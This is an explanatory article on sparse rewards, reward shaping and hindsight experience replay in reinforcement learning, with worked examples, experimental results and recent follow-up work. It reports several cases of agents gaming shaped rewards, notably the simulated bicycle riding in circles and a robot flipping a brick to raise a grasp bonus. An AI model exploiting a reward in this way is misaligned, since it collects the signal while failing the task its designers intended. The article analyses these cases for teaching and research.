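# Sparse goal rewards and hindsight relabelling as an alternative to hand-shaped rewards

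## What is a sparse goal reward, and why have rewards been shaped by hand?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise the total of a numerical signal, the reward. Engineers use it for robots, games and control problems where nobody can write down the right sequence of actions in advance, but someone still has to specify the reward. For many tasks the obvious choice is a signal that indicates only success or failure. Agents trained on this signal tended to learn very little, so designers have often replaced it with a more elaborate one. Hindsight relabelling, an alternative available since 2017, keeps the success-or-failure signal and reuses each failed attempt as if its goal had been something the agent did reach.

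### The basic terms, on one example

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push a box across a table to a mark. The *state* s is a full description of the scene at one moment: the angles and velocities of the arm's joints, and the position, rotation and velocity of the box. At each time step the agent picks an *action* a, here a small movement of the gripper, and the simulator produces the next state s′. A *policy* π is the rule that picks actions from states. An *episode* is one attempt, which starts with a fresh placement of the box and mark and ends when time runs out.

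After each action the agent receives a reward r. The *return* is the sum of the rewards to come, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Andrychowicz and colleagues set γ to 0.98, so a reward fifty steps away counts for about 0.36 of an immediate one.

The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Anyone who knew the Q-function of the best policy, written Q\*, could act perfectly by taking the highest-scoring action every time. Q\* satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, in which E stands for the average over possible next states:

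Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Many algorithms train a neural network until the two sides roughly agree. They train on single recorded steps (s, a, r, s′), which the agent keeps in a *replay buffer*. An *off-policy* algorithm can learn from steps that a different policy produced, such as an older version of its own, so it can reuse the steps in the buffer many times. Hindsight relabelling depends on this property.

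The mark moves from one episode to the next, so the agent needs a *goal-conditioned policy*, a rule that takes the desired goal g as an input along with the state. A *goal predicate* f_g(s) is a yes/no test of whether state s satisfies goal g. For the box, it equals 1 when the box is within some tolerance of the mark and 0 otherwise. In the pushing experiments, an episode counted as a success if the box ended less than 7 cm from the mark. A predicate can also leave most of the state unspecified, for example by requiring only that the box be somewhere on a given line.

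The *arrival time* T is the number of steps until the predicate first holds, or infinity if it never holds. Physics and policies both involve randomness, so T usually varies between attempts even with the same policy and goal.

### Two rewards for the same task

A *sparse reward* reports only whether the goal predicate holds. Andrychowicz and colleagues used −1 for every step on which it fails and 0 when it holds. Suppose that the box stays on the mark once it gets there, that no time limit applies, and that the reward at each step depends on the state at that step. Then the return depends on the arrival time and on nothing else:

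return = −(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = −(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.98, arriving after 10 steps gives a return of about −9.1, arriving after 50 gives about −31.8, and never arriving gives −50. A designer who prefers rewards of 0 and 1 can add 1 to the reward at every step. This raises every return by 50, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

A *shaped reward* has added terms, chosen by a designer, that guide the agent towards the goal. For the box the natural candidate is the squared distance to the mark with a minus sign in front. The two rewards look like this at four distances, with the shaped one in square metres:

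| Distance from box to mark | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | −1 | −0.09 |
| 20 cm | −1 | −0.04 |
| 8 cm | −1 | −0.0064 |
| 5 cm | 0 | −0.0025 |

The shaped reward changes whenever the box moves nearer to the goal or further from it, so even a clumsy nudge gives some information about which way to push. The sparse reward stays the same until the box is within 7 cm of the goal.

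This flat reward makes learning difficult because the agent has seen only −1 before its first success. A Q-function that predicts −50 for every action in every state fits those data perfectly, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. The agent can only move at random until it happens to reach the goal, and a randomly moving arm may seldom touch the box, let alone push it to a particular spot.

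Andrychowicz and colleagues isolated the problem in a toy task. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a randomly chosen target string. With 40 bits there are over a trillion strings, and an episode of 40 steps can visit at most 41 of them. A standard deep Q-learning agent with the sparse reward solved the task only up to 13 bits. Methods that encourage an agent to seek out unfamiliar states don't help here, because the agent already sees varied states and the space is too big to search.

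On a real robot, one can measure the chance of an accidental success before training. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, counted how often an untrained policy reached the goal within 20,000 steps and found that the count predicted whether learning would succeed. They judged an average of ten hits to be enough. With training batches of 256 recorded steps, ten hits put a goal-reaching step into roughly one batch in eight. The threshold is a rule of thumb for their own tasks and settings, but it shows roughly how rare accidental successes can be while still allowing the agent to learn.

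### What designers add, and what it costs

On longer tasks, an agent is very unlikely to succeed by accident. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) tried to train a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Random movement occasionally lifts a brick, but it almost never goes on to carry the brick over, line it up and press it down. With a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, the agent made no progress on the full task.

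Their remedy was a reward with five components, three for completed stages and two that vary smoothly with distance. Andrychowicz and colleagues later cited it as a typical case of laborious engineering, a cost "consisting of five relatively complicated terms", although Popov and colleagues wrote it as a reward. The agent receives, at each step, the amount in the first row that applies:

| Situation | Reward for the step |
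|---|---|
| The bricks are stacked | 1 |
| The first brick is off the table | 0.25, plus up to 0.25 more as it nears the stacking position |
| The fingers are around the first brick | 0.125 |
| None of these | 0 to 0.125, rising as the fingers near the brick |

The smooth parts have the form 1 − tanh²(w·d), where d is a distance and w is a scale that the designer picks. This function is 1 at zero distance and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The designer also has to choose how high a brick must be to count as lifted, how large a region counts as "around the brick", and how much each stage is worth relative to the next. None of these numbers is part of the goal itself, which consists only of the test for stacked bricks.

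Popov and colleagues added the reward components a few at a time. With a bonus for grasping, the agent learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a bonus for reaching the brick made it learn to grasp much faster, but it did not progress beyond grasping. It learned to stack only with the full set of components, including smooth terms that guide the fingers to the brick and the brick to its place. This took fewer than 10 million steps of experience.

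They ran into failures that were not obvious from reading any of the reward terms. In one version, the agent picked up the brick in a grip that made stacking impossible. In another, it flipped the brick over because this raised the point on the brick that the grasp bonus mistakenly used as its reference. Another agent held on to the brick and did not stack it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. The smooth terms are also harder to use outside simulation, since they require the positions of both bricks at every step and a real robot needs extra equipment to measure them.

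In another experiment in the same paper, Popov and colleagues kept the plain reward for stacked bricks but started episodes at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task. Some episodes therefore began a few movements from success. The agent learned to stack within a million steps in every training run, without any shaping. This suggests that the sparse reward described the task well enough, but the agent had lacked any experience of success. The method still needs outside help, because somebody must first supply a competent controller or a human demonstrator.

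Shaping can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose the box sits 8 cm from the mark, just outside the tolerance, and a final push would centre it nine times in ten but would otherwise knock it back to 30 cm for good. Under the sparse reward, leaving the box alone earns a total of -50 and pushing earns -5 on average, so the agent should push. Under the squared-distance reward, leaving it alone earns -0.0064 a step, or -0.32 in total, while pushing earns -0.45 on average. The best policy for the shaped reward therefore leaves the box just short of the mark, and every such episode fails the designer's test.

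The best-known documented case of an agent collecting a shaping reward without doing its task involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) took the idea of shaping from behavioural psychology and trained an agent to balance and then to ride to a goal. Klassen (2016) reproduces their account of the failure in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each lap that approached the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

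### When shaping terms cancel

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which added rewards avoid this kind of trouble. A three-state loop illustrates the main idea. An agent starts at A and can go to B and then to C. From C it can either step to the goal, which ends the episode with a reward of 1, or return to A.

Suppose the designer gives a bonus of 1 for each step that brings the agent closer to the goal and nothing for a step away from it. A lap from A through B and C back to A then earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and the agent can repeat it forever. With γ = 0.98, the discounted return is about 33.7 for circling forever and about 3.9 for going straight to the goal, including the goal reward, so circling is the optimal policy.

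Now let the designer assign each state a number Φ, its *potential*, and pay the agent for the change in potential at each step. Take minus the number of steps to the goal: −3 at A, −2 at B, −1 at C and 0 at the goal. Ignoring the discount for a moment, the two kinds of bonus compare as follows over one lap:

| Step | Progress bonus | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +1 | +1 |
| B to C | +1 | +1 |
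| C to A | 0 | −2 |
| Whole lap | +2 | 0 |

The changes cancel because each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. They therefore sum to zero if the agent returns to where it started.

With discounting, the added term needs a factor of γ on the new state's potential for the cancellation to be exact:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path the discounted sum of these terms collapses to minus the potential of the first state, plus a remainder that vanishes if the path runs on forever or ends where Φ is 0. In the example that sum is 3 for the agent that goes straight to the goal and 3 for the agent that circles endlessly. The shaping no longer favours either, and the reward at the goal decides. (If a time limit cuts an episode off somewhere else, a remainder does survive, and the designer has to deal with it.)

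The theorem of Ng and colleagues says that if the added reward has this form, every optimal policy for the shaped task is also optimal for the original task, and the other way round. The proof takes a few lines. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max over a′ of (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. Shaping therefore lowers the score of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that the same identity holds for the value of any fixed policy, so policies that are nearly optimal under the shaped reward are also nearly optimal under the original reward.

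Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Without further assumptions about the task, an added reward of any other form may make a bad policy optimal. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with the forward result in 1975 and add that the converse rests on an assumption about the transition dynamics. The theorem does not cover the squared-distance reward for the box, because that reward favours being near the mark at every step, whereas a potential-based term would reward only getting nearer.

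The theorem holds for every potential Φ, so it doesn't help a designer choose one. Setting Φ = 0 everywhere is safe but has no effect. Setting Φ(s) to the best achievable return from s would make learning easy, but a designer who knew that function would already have solved the task. Designers therefore have to guess at a potential between these extremes. For a grid on which moves succeed 80 per cent of the time, Klassen's slides use minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. This is a fair estimate of the return when each step gives a reward of −1, but few robot tasks have such an obvious estimate.

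A poorly chosen potential does not change the optimal policy, though it can waste training time. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial Q-values include the potential. The potential is thus a first guess that experience must correct where it is wrong. The guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy does not cover what a neural network will have learned after limited training.

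A plausible potential may help the agent very little. In the box example, let Φ be minus the distance from the box to the mark. Until the arm touches the box, Φ stays the same, so every movement earns the same added reward and the agent still has to find the box by accident. A designer can add a term for the distance between gripper and box, and perhaps another for the side from which the gripper approaches. Each addition can keep to the safe form, but the designer is again working out by hand how the task should be done.

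## How does hindsight relabelling learn from failed attempts?

Hindsight relabelling adds nothing to the reward and lets the agent learn more from attempts it has already made. If the robot arm pushes the box to the wrong place, the recording is still a good example of how to get the box to that place. Because the policy is goal-conditioned, the agent can use the example later, when asked to move the box there or somewhere nearby.

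### From a table of goals to one network

The idea is older than deep learning. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, considered agents whose goal keeps changing, such as a delivery robot with a new destination for each trip. Her algorithm, DG learning, keeps a table with an entry DG(s, a, g) for every combination of state, action and goal. The entry estimates the number of steps to g if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. It is 0 if s is already the goal. Otherwise, after each step from s to s′, the algorithm moves the entry some way towards

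1 + min over a′ of DG(s′, a′, g)

which is one for the step just taken, plus the best estimate from the new state.

This update doesn't depend on why the agent took the action. Kaelbling wrote in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, a companion paper, that the goal matters "only for bookkeeping purposes". A robot that passes the kitchen while looking for the post room has gathered data it can use to learn the way to the kitchen. Kaelbling therefore updated the entries for every goal after every step, which she called all-goals updating. On tasks where the goal changed, this method learned to perform well with about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning needed.

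Using a table limits how many goals all-goals updating can handle. The work per step grows with the number of goals, and if every state can be a goal, the table needs an entry for each pair of states and each action. The 40-bit version of the bit-flipping task would need about 5 × 10²⁵ entries. The entries are also independent, so learning to reach the kitchen doesn't help the robot reach the post room. Kaelbling noted that all-goals updating doesn't speed up learning for the agent's current goal, so it helps only if the agent is later given one of the other goals.

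In *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015), Schaul, Horgan and colleagues replaced the table with one neural network that takes both the state and the goal as inputs. Nearby goals usually have similar values, so a network trained on some goals can estimate the values for others reasonably well. In a small grid world with deadly lava squares, a network trained on half of the possible goals gave useful values for the other half. Extrapolating to more distant goals was harder. In a four-room maze, a network trained on goals in three of the rooms produced a policy for the fourth that scored about 24 on a scale where random movement scores 0 and the best policy scores 100.

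To train such a network from rewards, Schaul and colleagues picked a recorded step and a goal at random, then updated the network as if the agent had been pursuing that goal. This works in a small grid, where a random goal is quite often the square the agent has just entered. In the 40-bit task, a random target almost never matches the string the agent has just produced, so practically every reward is −1 again. HER changed this by taking the replay goals from states the agent had reached.

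### The algorithm

HER needs an off-policy learner and two functions. One is the goal predicate f_g(s). The other is a mapping m that takes any state and returns a goal which that state satisfies, so that f_m(s)(s) = 1 for every s. For the box, m(s) is the box's current position, so the distance to the goal is zero, within the 7 cm tolerance. If a goal specifies the whole state, m(s) is s. If it specifies only one coordinate, m(s) is that coordinate. Andrychowicz and colleagues considered this mapping a mild requirement, which is true for goals that are positions.

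Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. Draw a goal g and a starting state. Run the current policy towards g, with some random movement mixed in, and record the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and the actions.
2. For each recorded step from s to s′, compute the reward for g and store the step in the replay buffer together with g.
3. Pick one or more replay goals g′. The simplest version uses a single one, m(s_T), the goal that the final state satisfies.
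4. For each replay goal, compute the reward of the same step again, as 0 if f_g′(s′) = 1 and −1 otherwise, and store another copy of the step with g′ in place of g.
5. Draw random batches from the buffer and train the Q-function on them in the usual way, with the goal as an extra input.

The learner treats original and relabelled steps alike. To see why this is legitimate, consider the Bellman equation for a replay goal:

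Q\*(s, a, g′) = E[ r_g′ + γ · max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′, g′) ]

The average is over the states that can follow action a in state s. The goal affects which action the agent picks, but not what that action does. A given push moves a box the same way whatever the agent was aiming for. The recorded s′ is therefore a valid sample for any goal, and the program can compute the reward r_g′ from the predicate without running the attempt again.

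The original goal influences which states and actions end up in the buffer. An agent pursuing g′ would have acted differently, so an on-policy algorithm, which assumes that its data come from the policy it is currently improving, would learn incorrectly from the relabelled data. An off-policy algorithm doesn't make this assumption. However, HER picks g′ after the outcome is known, which is harmless if outcomes are deterministic but can distort the estimates if they are random.

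### A three-bit example

Take the bit-flipping task with three bits. The agent starts at 000, its goal is 111, and it flips bit 1, then bit 2, then bit 1 again. It ends at 010, having never reached 111. The replay goal is the final state:

| State | Action | New state | Reward for goal 111 | Reward for goal 010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | flip bit 1 | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| 100 | flip bit 2 | 110 | −1 | −1 |
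| 110 | flip bit 1 | 010 | −1 | 0 |

Every reward in the attempt is −1 under the original goal, but under the replay goal, 010, the last action succeeds and earns 0. The Bellman equation carries the effect of this success back to the earlier actions. If we assume for simplicity that the task ends at the goal and γ = 0.98, the last action is worth 0 for the replay goal. The one before it is worth −1 + 0.98 × 0 = −1, and the first is worth −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98.

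The recorded route to 010 is a detour, since flipping bit 2 at the start would have reached it in one step. The agent doesn't learn to repeat the detour, because Q-learning scores actions rather than copying them. Once the buffer holds a step from 000 to 010, that step scores 0 for this goal, and the agent chooses it over the action that scores −1.98.

So far the agent has learned nothing about 111. It learns to reach 111 because the network generalises. In the last row, bit 1 differed from the goal and flipping it helped. Flipping bit 1 helps whenever the state and goal differ in that bit, and a network that takes both as inputs can learn this pattern from enough examples. Kaelbling's table could not generalise in this way, which is what allows an agent to reach a target string that it never saw during training.

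Andrychowicz and colleagues ran this task with a small network of one hidden layer. The standard deep Q-learning agent managed only 13 bits, but with HER it solved the task for up to 50 bits, a length with more than 10¹⁵ possible strings. The task suits the method unusually well, though, because the outcome of every action is certain, every string can be reached from every other, and one simple rule solves all cases. The result shows that the mechanism works, but it's weak evidence about how well the method would do on a robot.

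### Pushing, sliding and lifting

The robot experiments used a simulated arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The learner was DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions in which one network outputs the action and another estimates its Q-value. There were three tasks:

- **Pushing.** This is the box task from before, with the gripper's fingers locked so that it can't grasp.
- **Sliding.** The arm hits a puck so that it slides across a slippery table and stops at a target beyond the arm's reach.
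- **Pick-and-place.** The arm lifts a box to a target 10 to 45 cm up in the air.

Each attempt lasted 50 steps. Pick-and-place had the same 7 cm tolerance as pushing. Sliding had a generous tolerance of 20 cm, since a circle of that radius covers about a third of the 60 cm square that contained the targets. All the tasks used the sparse reward, but pushing added a penalty when objects sank into each other, which the simulator permits. Each result is an average over five training runs with different random seeds.

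DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states produced some progress on sliding and none on the others. DDPG with HER solved all three almost perfectly, after two and a half hours of training on eight processor cores for pushing and pick-and-place and six hours for sliding. (It failed on all three when a simple distance-based reward replaced the sparse one.)

For the pick-and-place task, Andrychowicz and colleagues recorded a single state in which the gripper already held the box, and started half of the training attempts from there. They could not train the task at all without this state, probably because relabelling can only use goals that the agent has reached. An arm that moves at random leaves the box on the table, so all its replay goals lie on the table too, and the agent can't learn lifting from them. Popov and colleagues similarly started stacking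 attempts from states along a competent controller's path, though one recorded state is much easier to supply. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they could do without the recorded state if some of the targets lay on the table and some in the air. The agent could then learn to handle the box on the easier targets first.

They also tested whether HER helps when only one goal matters. With the same target in every attempt, DDPG with HER still did much better than DDPG alone. But it learned more slowly than when the targets varied, so they recommended training on many goals even if only one matters. Kaelbling's table gave no such benefit for the current goal, and the difference presumably comes from the shared network.

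Finally, they moved a pick-and-place policy from the simulator to a physical robot without further training. The policy succeeded in two of five trials. It had learned from exact positions, so small errors in the camera's estimate of the box's position made it fail. They retrained it in simulation with random noise of about 1 cm added to its observations, and it then succeeded in five of five.

Five trials are very few, since a policy that works 55 per cent of the time would still succeed in all five about once in twenty. A separate network estimated the box's position from one camera image at the start. The policy then ran inside a simulator initialised with that estimate, and the real arm copied the simulated joint angles. The trials therefore show that the learned movements carry over to real hardware, but not that the policy can react if the real box slips.

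### Which goals to replay

The simplest version of HER gives each step one replay goal, the one reached at the end. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared this with three other strategies, which give each step k replay goals:

| Strategy | Source of the replay goals |
|---|---|
| final | the last state of the attempt |
| future | k random states that came later than the step in the same attempt |
| episode | k random states from the same attempt, earlier or later |
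| random | k random states from the whole of training so far |

Every strategy except "random" solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly, whatever the value of k. Only "future" solved sliding almost perfectly, and with k set to 4 or 8 it did best on every task.

The three-bit example shows the likely reasons. The "random" strategy, which is close to what Schaul and colleagues had done, mostly picks strings that the attempt never visited, so most of the rewards stay at −1. The "episode" strategy may give the last step the goal 100, which the agent had already passed and was moving away from. With "future", every replay goal is one that the agent went on to reach from that step, and many are only a few steps away, where the estimates are easiest to get right. The first step in the example would get 100, 110 or 010 as its goal, whereas "final" always gives it 010.

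Values of k above 8 made performance worse. With k = 4, one step in five in the buffer keeps its original goal, and with k = 8 it is one in nine. Andrychowicz and colleagues attributed the decline to the original goals becoming so rare. Steps that keep their original goal are the only ones that cover the targets people ask for, including those the agent still misses. Relabelled steps under "future" always lead to their goal, so a buffer made up mostly of them contains few examples of failure.

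The replay goals also get harder over time without anybody planning it. Early on, the arm barely moves the box, so the replay goals are close by. As the policy improves, the arm moves the box further and the goals become more distant. Andrychowicz and colleagues described this as an implicit curriculum. The curriculum depends on the agent making some progress by accident, as the recorded grasp shows.

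### What has changed since 2017

HER is now a standard component and the usual baseline for newer methods. *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, uses it for the original reason, which is that the agent hardly ever reaches its given goal early in training, so without relabelling the buffer holds almost only failures. The paper also reports that rewards of −1 and 0 worked worse in its experiments than rewards of 0 and 1, even though both rank policies the same way in the simple setting where they differ by a constant.

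Much of the later work concerns the mapping m, which the 2017 experiments took for granted. Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025), in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, studied planning puzzles in which a state is a set of logical facts, such as "block 1 is on block 2", and a goal is a smaller set of facts that must hold. Suppose the goal is a tower of four particular blocks, and the agent has stacked only two of them. They compared three ways to relabel the attempt:

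- **State HER** makes the entire final state the new goal, including the position of every block that has nothing to do with the tower.
- **Propositional HER** keeps the largest part of the original goal that the agent achieved, here the two blocks in their right order.
- **Lifted HER** keeps only the pattern, so a stack of any two blocks would also count as a partial tower.

Three versions of hindsight experience replay (HER) were trained on small puzzles and tested on 1,500 larger ones. In the block-stacking puzzles, for instance, training used up to 14 blocks and testing used 20 to 50. Propositional HER solved 82.4 per cent of the test puzzles, lifted HER 78.6 per cent and state HER 51.0 per cent. LAMA, a conventional planning program that can backtrack, solved 80.8 per cent. The HER figures come from the best of ten training runs for each kind of puzzle, chosen on a separate set of puzzles.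 State HER is the closest of the three to the original algorithm, and its replay goals can be harder than the real goal because they specify many irrelevant details.

The best choice of mapping depends on the task. In a maze, the goal is a single fact, the agent's location, so it cannot be partly achieved. Propositional HER found no successful attempt to learn from in 120 hours, while lifted HER replaced the target location with the one the agent had reached and learned to solve every test maze. All the variants failed on puzzles where chance too rarely produced outcomes the agent could learn from. In one such puzzle, a truck must bring several packages to the same place, one at a time. The agents occasionally delivered one package by chance but almost never two, and they mostly learned to deliver just one.

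Ståhlberg and Geffner also describe a failure that relabelling itself seems to cause. In one puzzle, the agent has to feed a group of children, some of whom can't eat gluten. If it gives too much of the gluten-free food to children who can eat gluten, it can no longer finish. But relabelling turns the attempt into a success at feeding the children who have already eaten. Ståhlberg and Geffner suspect that learning was unreliable on this puzzle because the data contained nothing about how to avoid running out of gluten-free food.

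*Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay* (Romio, Melchiades and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of m. If the arm never touches the box, the box's position stays the same at every later step. The replay goal is then already satisfied, every reward is 0, and the agent learns nothing about which movements matter. The paper's hierarchical learner, which trains several sub-policies and a rule for switching between them, was especially prone to this problem. Its method, 2HER, discards attempts in which the object hardly moved, starts with a high k and lowers it during training, and adds replay goals taken from the gripper's positions. On the simulated pushing, sliding and lifting tasks, it succeeded up to 90 per cent of the time, against less than 11 per cent for the same learner with ordinary HER or without HER.

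This gain came with some hand-shaping. Romio and colleagues reward the agent partly for having the object at the target and partly for having the gripper at the object, with a weight C between 0 and 1 on the second part. In the sliding task the target is out of reach, so an agent that slides the puck there and leaves it loses C per step, while one that keeps its gripper at the puck loses 1 − C. If C is above one half, an agent that gives enough weight to future rewards does better by holding on to the puck than by sliding it to the target, so the designer again has to set C correctly.

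Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, returned to Kaelbling's idea of updating every goal after every step. Their network, LEO, takes only the state as input and outputs a Q-value for every combination of goal and action, so one pass covers all the goals. With 512 goals, this ran only 34 per cent slower than training on a single goal, and 264 times faster than storing 512 relabelled copies of each step. LEO also needs no mapping m, only a way to compute the reward for each goal. This matters in their test environment, the computer game Craftax, where one state can satisfy many goals at once, such as standing next to a tree and owning exactly five pieces of wood.

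LEO beat a comparable learner with HER on the full game, but HER did better on a simpler version with 136 goals. Matthews and colleagues attribute this to LEO's network having to spread its capacity over all goals when the agent needs to reach only one. They therefore trained an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside LEO, and the combination did well on both versions. When trained alone, the ordinary network never solved the goal of collecting a piece of coal. When trained with LEO, it learned from the occasional successes of LEO's rough early policy and ended up better than LEO at this goal. LEO requires a finite list of goals, so a continuous target such as a position on a table has to be rounded to a point on a grid.

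Another line of work keeps the replay goals of HER and changes what the agent learns from them. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, add two terms to the training of the policy. One makes the agent more likely to repeat an action that led to a goal, whenever it wants that goal again. The other pulls the policy for the desired goal towards a blend of what the agent would do for goals it has visited, in the hope that these can serve as stepping stones. The success rates on three simulated tasks, in per cent, were as follows, where SAC is the off-policy learner that GCHR builds on:

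| Method | Pushing | Pick-and-place | Moving fingertips to set positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG with HER | 10.2 | 15.3 | 23.4 |
| SAC with HER | 9.4 | 10.8 | 17.6 |
| GCHR | 60.5 | 35.4 | 75.5 |

The 10 per cent result for pushing is far below the near-perfect results of 2017, probably because the agents had less training. An epoch in Lei and colleagues' learning curves has 2,000 steps, while one in the 2017 schedule works out at 40,000 or more. If so, the table measures how quickly each method learns rather than how good it eventually gets. Lei and colleagues' theory also assumes that all states which satisfy a goal are about equally good starting points for reaching other goals. That assumption fails for Popov and colleagues' agent, which lifted a brick in a grip that made stacking impossible.

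In 2026 several groups applied relabelling to systems that take their goals in words. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to robot policies that act on camera images and a written instruction. When the robot fails at a task, the method relabels the attempt with a task it did accomplish and trains on that. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) describes similar work on language-model agents, including AgentHER, which rewrites the goals of failed multi-step attempts in a four-stage process. In these cases the mapping m is no longer trivial, because it has to produce a correct description of what the attempt achieved.

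*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to wrong answers in arithmetic, relabelling the model's working with the result it leads to. If the question was 12 × 7 + 5 and the model subtracted the 5, the model can learn from its working as a correct solution to 12 × 7 − 5. An error such as 7 × 8 = 54 is harder to reuse, since no change to the question makes that line correct.

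## Do sparse rewards lead to better behaviour than shaped ones?

Relabelling makes it practical to train on a sparse reward, but an agent trained on a shaped reward might still behave better. Some direct comparisons favour sparse rewards and others favour shaped ones. Agents usually start learning sooner with shaped rewards. Which reward leads to better final behaviour seems to depend mostly on how often an untrained agent reaches the goal by accident, and on whether the shaping terms match the steps the task requires.

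### Distance rewards in the HER experiments

Andrychowicz and colleagues repeated their pushing, sliding and pick-and-place experiments with a shaped reward in place of the sparse one. It had the form

r = λ·|g − x|^p − |g − x′|^p

where g is the target, x and x′ are the object's positions before and after the action, and the experimenter sets λ and p. If λ is 0, the agent loses reward at every step according to the object's distance from the target. If λ is 1, it gains reward for bringing the object nearer and loses reward for moving it away. These look like different incentives. Without a time limit, though, the discounted return in the second case is the starting distance (to the power p) plus 1 − γ times the return in the first case. The agent can't change the starting distance, so both rewards favour the same policies.

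DDPG failed on all three tasks with every distance-based reward tried, whether or not it used HER. The least bad of these rewards was the negative squared distance. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rescaling the distances to give rewards of about the same size as the sparse ones, capping large distances, and adding a term that encouraged the gripper to move towards the object. None of these changes led to successful training.

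They suggested two reasons. The first is that the reward and the test for success measured different things, as in the earlier example where the best policy left the box just short of the mark.

The second reason is that a distance reward penalises clumsy pushes. Suppose the box is 20 cm from the mark, and a beginner's push is as likely to leave it at 30 cm as at 10 cm. Under the squared-distance reward, the agent loses 0.04 a step if the box stays put and 0.05 a step on average after the push. An agent that can't yet steer the box therefore does best to leave it alone, and some of the trained agents did learn not to touch it. Under the sparse reward, the agent gets −1 a step whether it makes that push or not.

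The experiment covers only simple shaping that uses almost no knowledge of the task. Andrychowicz and colleagues noted that successful manipulation agents trained without demonstrations usually had more complicated rewards, such as the five-part reward that Popov and colleagues used for stacking bricks. They also noted that squared distance does work as a reward in the bit-flipping task, where every action immediately brings the string one bit closer to the target or one bit further away. In the pushing task, the distance from box to mark gives no guidance until the arm touches the box. Some reward that makes learning easy must exist for every task, but they thought that designing it might sometimes be almost as hard as programming the behaviour directly.

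### Arriving as soon as possible

Vasan and colleagues made a more detailed comparison, without relabelling. In their main simulated task, Reacher, an arm with two joints has to move its fingertip to a random target and stay there. The easy and hard versions differ in the size of the target. They trained the off-policy learner SAC with the same settings on three versions of the task:

| Version | Reward at each step | When the episode ends |
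|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip reaches the target and has almost stopped |

They trained 30 agents on each version. The guiding agents learned fastest, the contact agents somewhat more slowly, and the minimum-time agents slowest, with the most variation between runs. But when they tested each finished policy over 500 episodes, the minimum-time agents reached the target about three times as fast as the others in the easy version and about twice as fast in the hard version. These agents also stayed inside the target for longer.

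Vasan and colleagues then scored all the agents on the guiding reward. The minimum-time agents roughly matched the guiding agents on the easy version and beat them on the hard one, even though the guiding agents had trained to maximise that reward. A mismatch between reward and goal therefore can't explain the result on the hard version. Presumably the guiding agents had settled on a mediocre policy that further training didn't improve.

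Sparseness alone does not explain the result, because agents trained on the equally sparse contact reward performed worse. The minimum-time agents also had to come almost to rest before an episode would end, which may partly explain why they stayed in the target longer. The experiment therefore compares three task designs that differ in more than their rewards. Reacher also has no irreversible mistakes, so the experiment cannot show how a reward of −1 per step affects an agent's willingness to take risks.

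Even when a sparse reward works, it doesn't always produce a better final policy. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two rewards for an agent that turns a crystal to a target orientation. Both include a bonus of 100 for reaching the target. One also scores the direction and size of every turn, while the other subtracts 1 per step. In five training runs with each reward, the agents given the sparser one learned more slowly and reached the same final performance.

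### Resets and accidental successes

Vasan and colleagues' sparse agents had no relabelled successes to learn from, so they needed to hit the goal by accident, about ten times in 20,000 steps by the rule of thumb described earlier. One way to get more hits is to change how often the agent restarts. When a time limit runs out, the experimenter moves the arm to a new starting position and leaves the goal where it is.

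A long time limit gives the agent more time to reach the target, but a randomly moving agent can get stuck somewhere unhelpful, and a short limit gets it out sooner. Vasan and colleagues counted hits under a range of limits in Reacher and in Ball-in-Cup, where the agent has to get a ball into a cup. The count varied greatly with the limit, and agents learned better under the limits that produced more hits.

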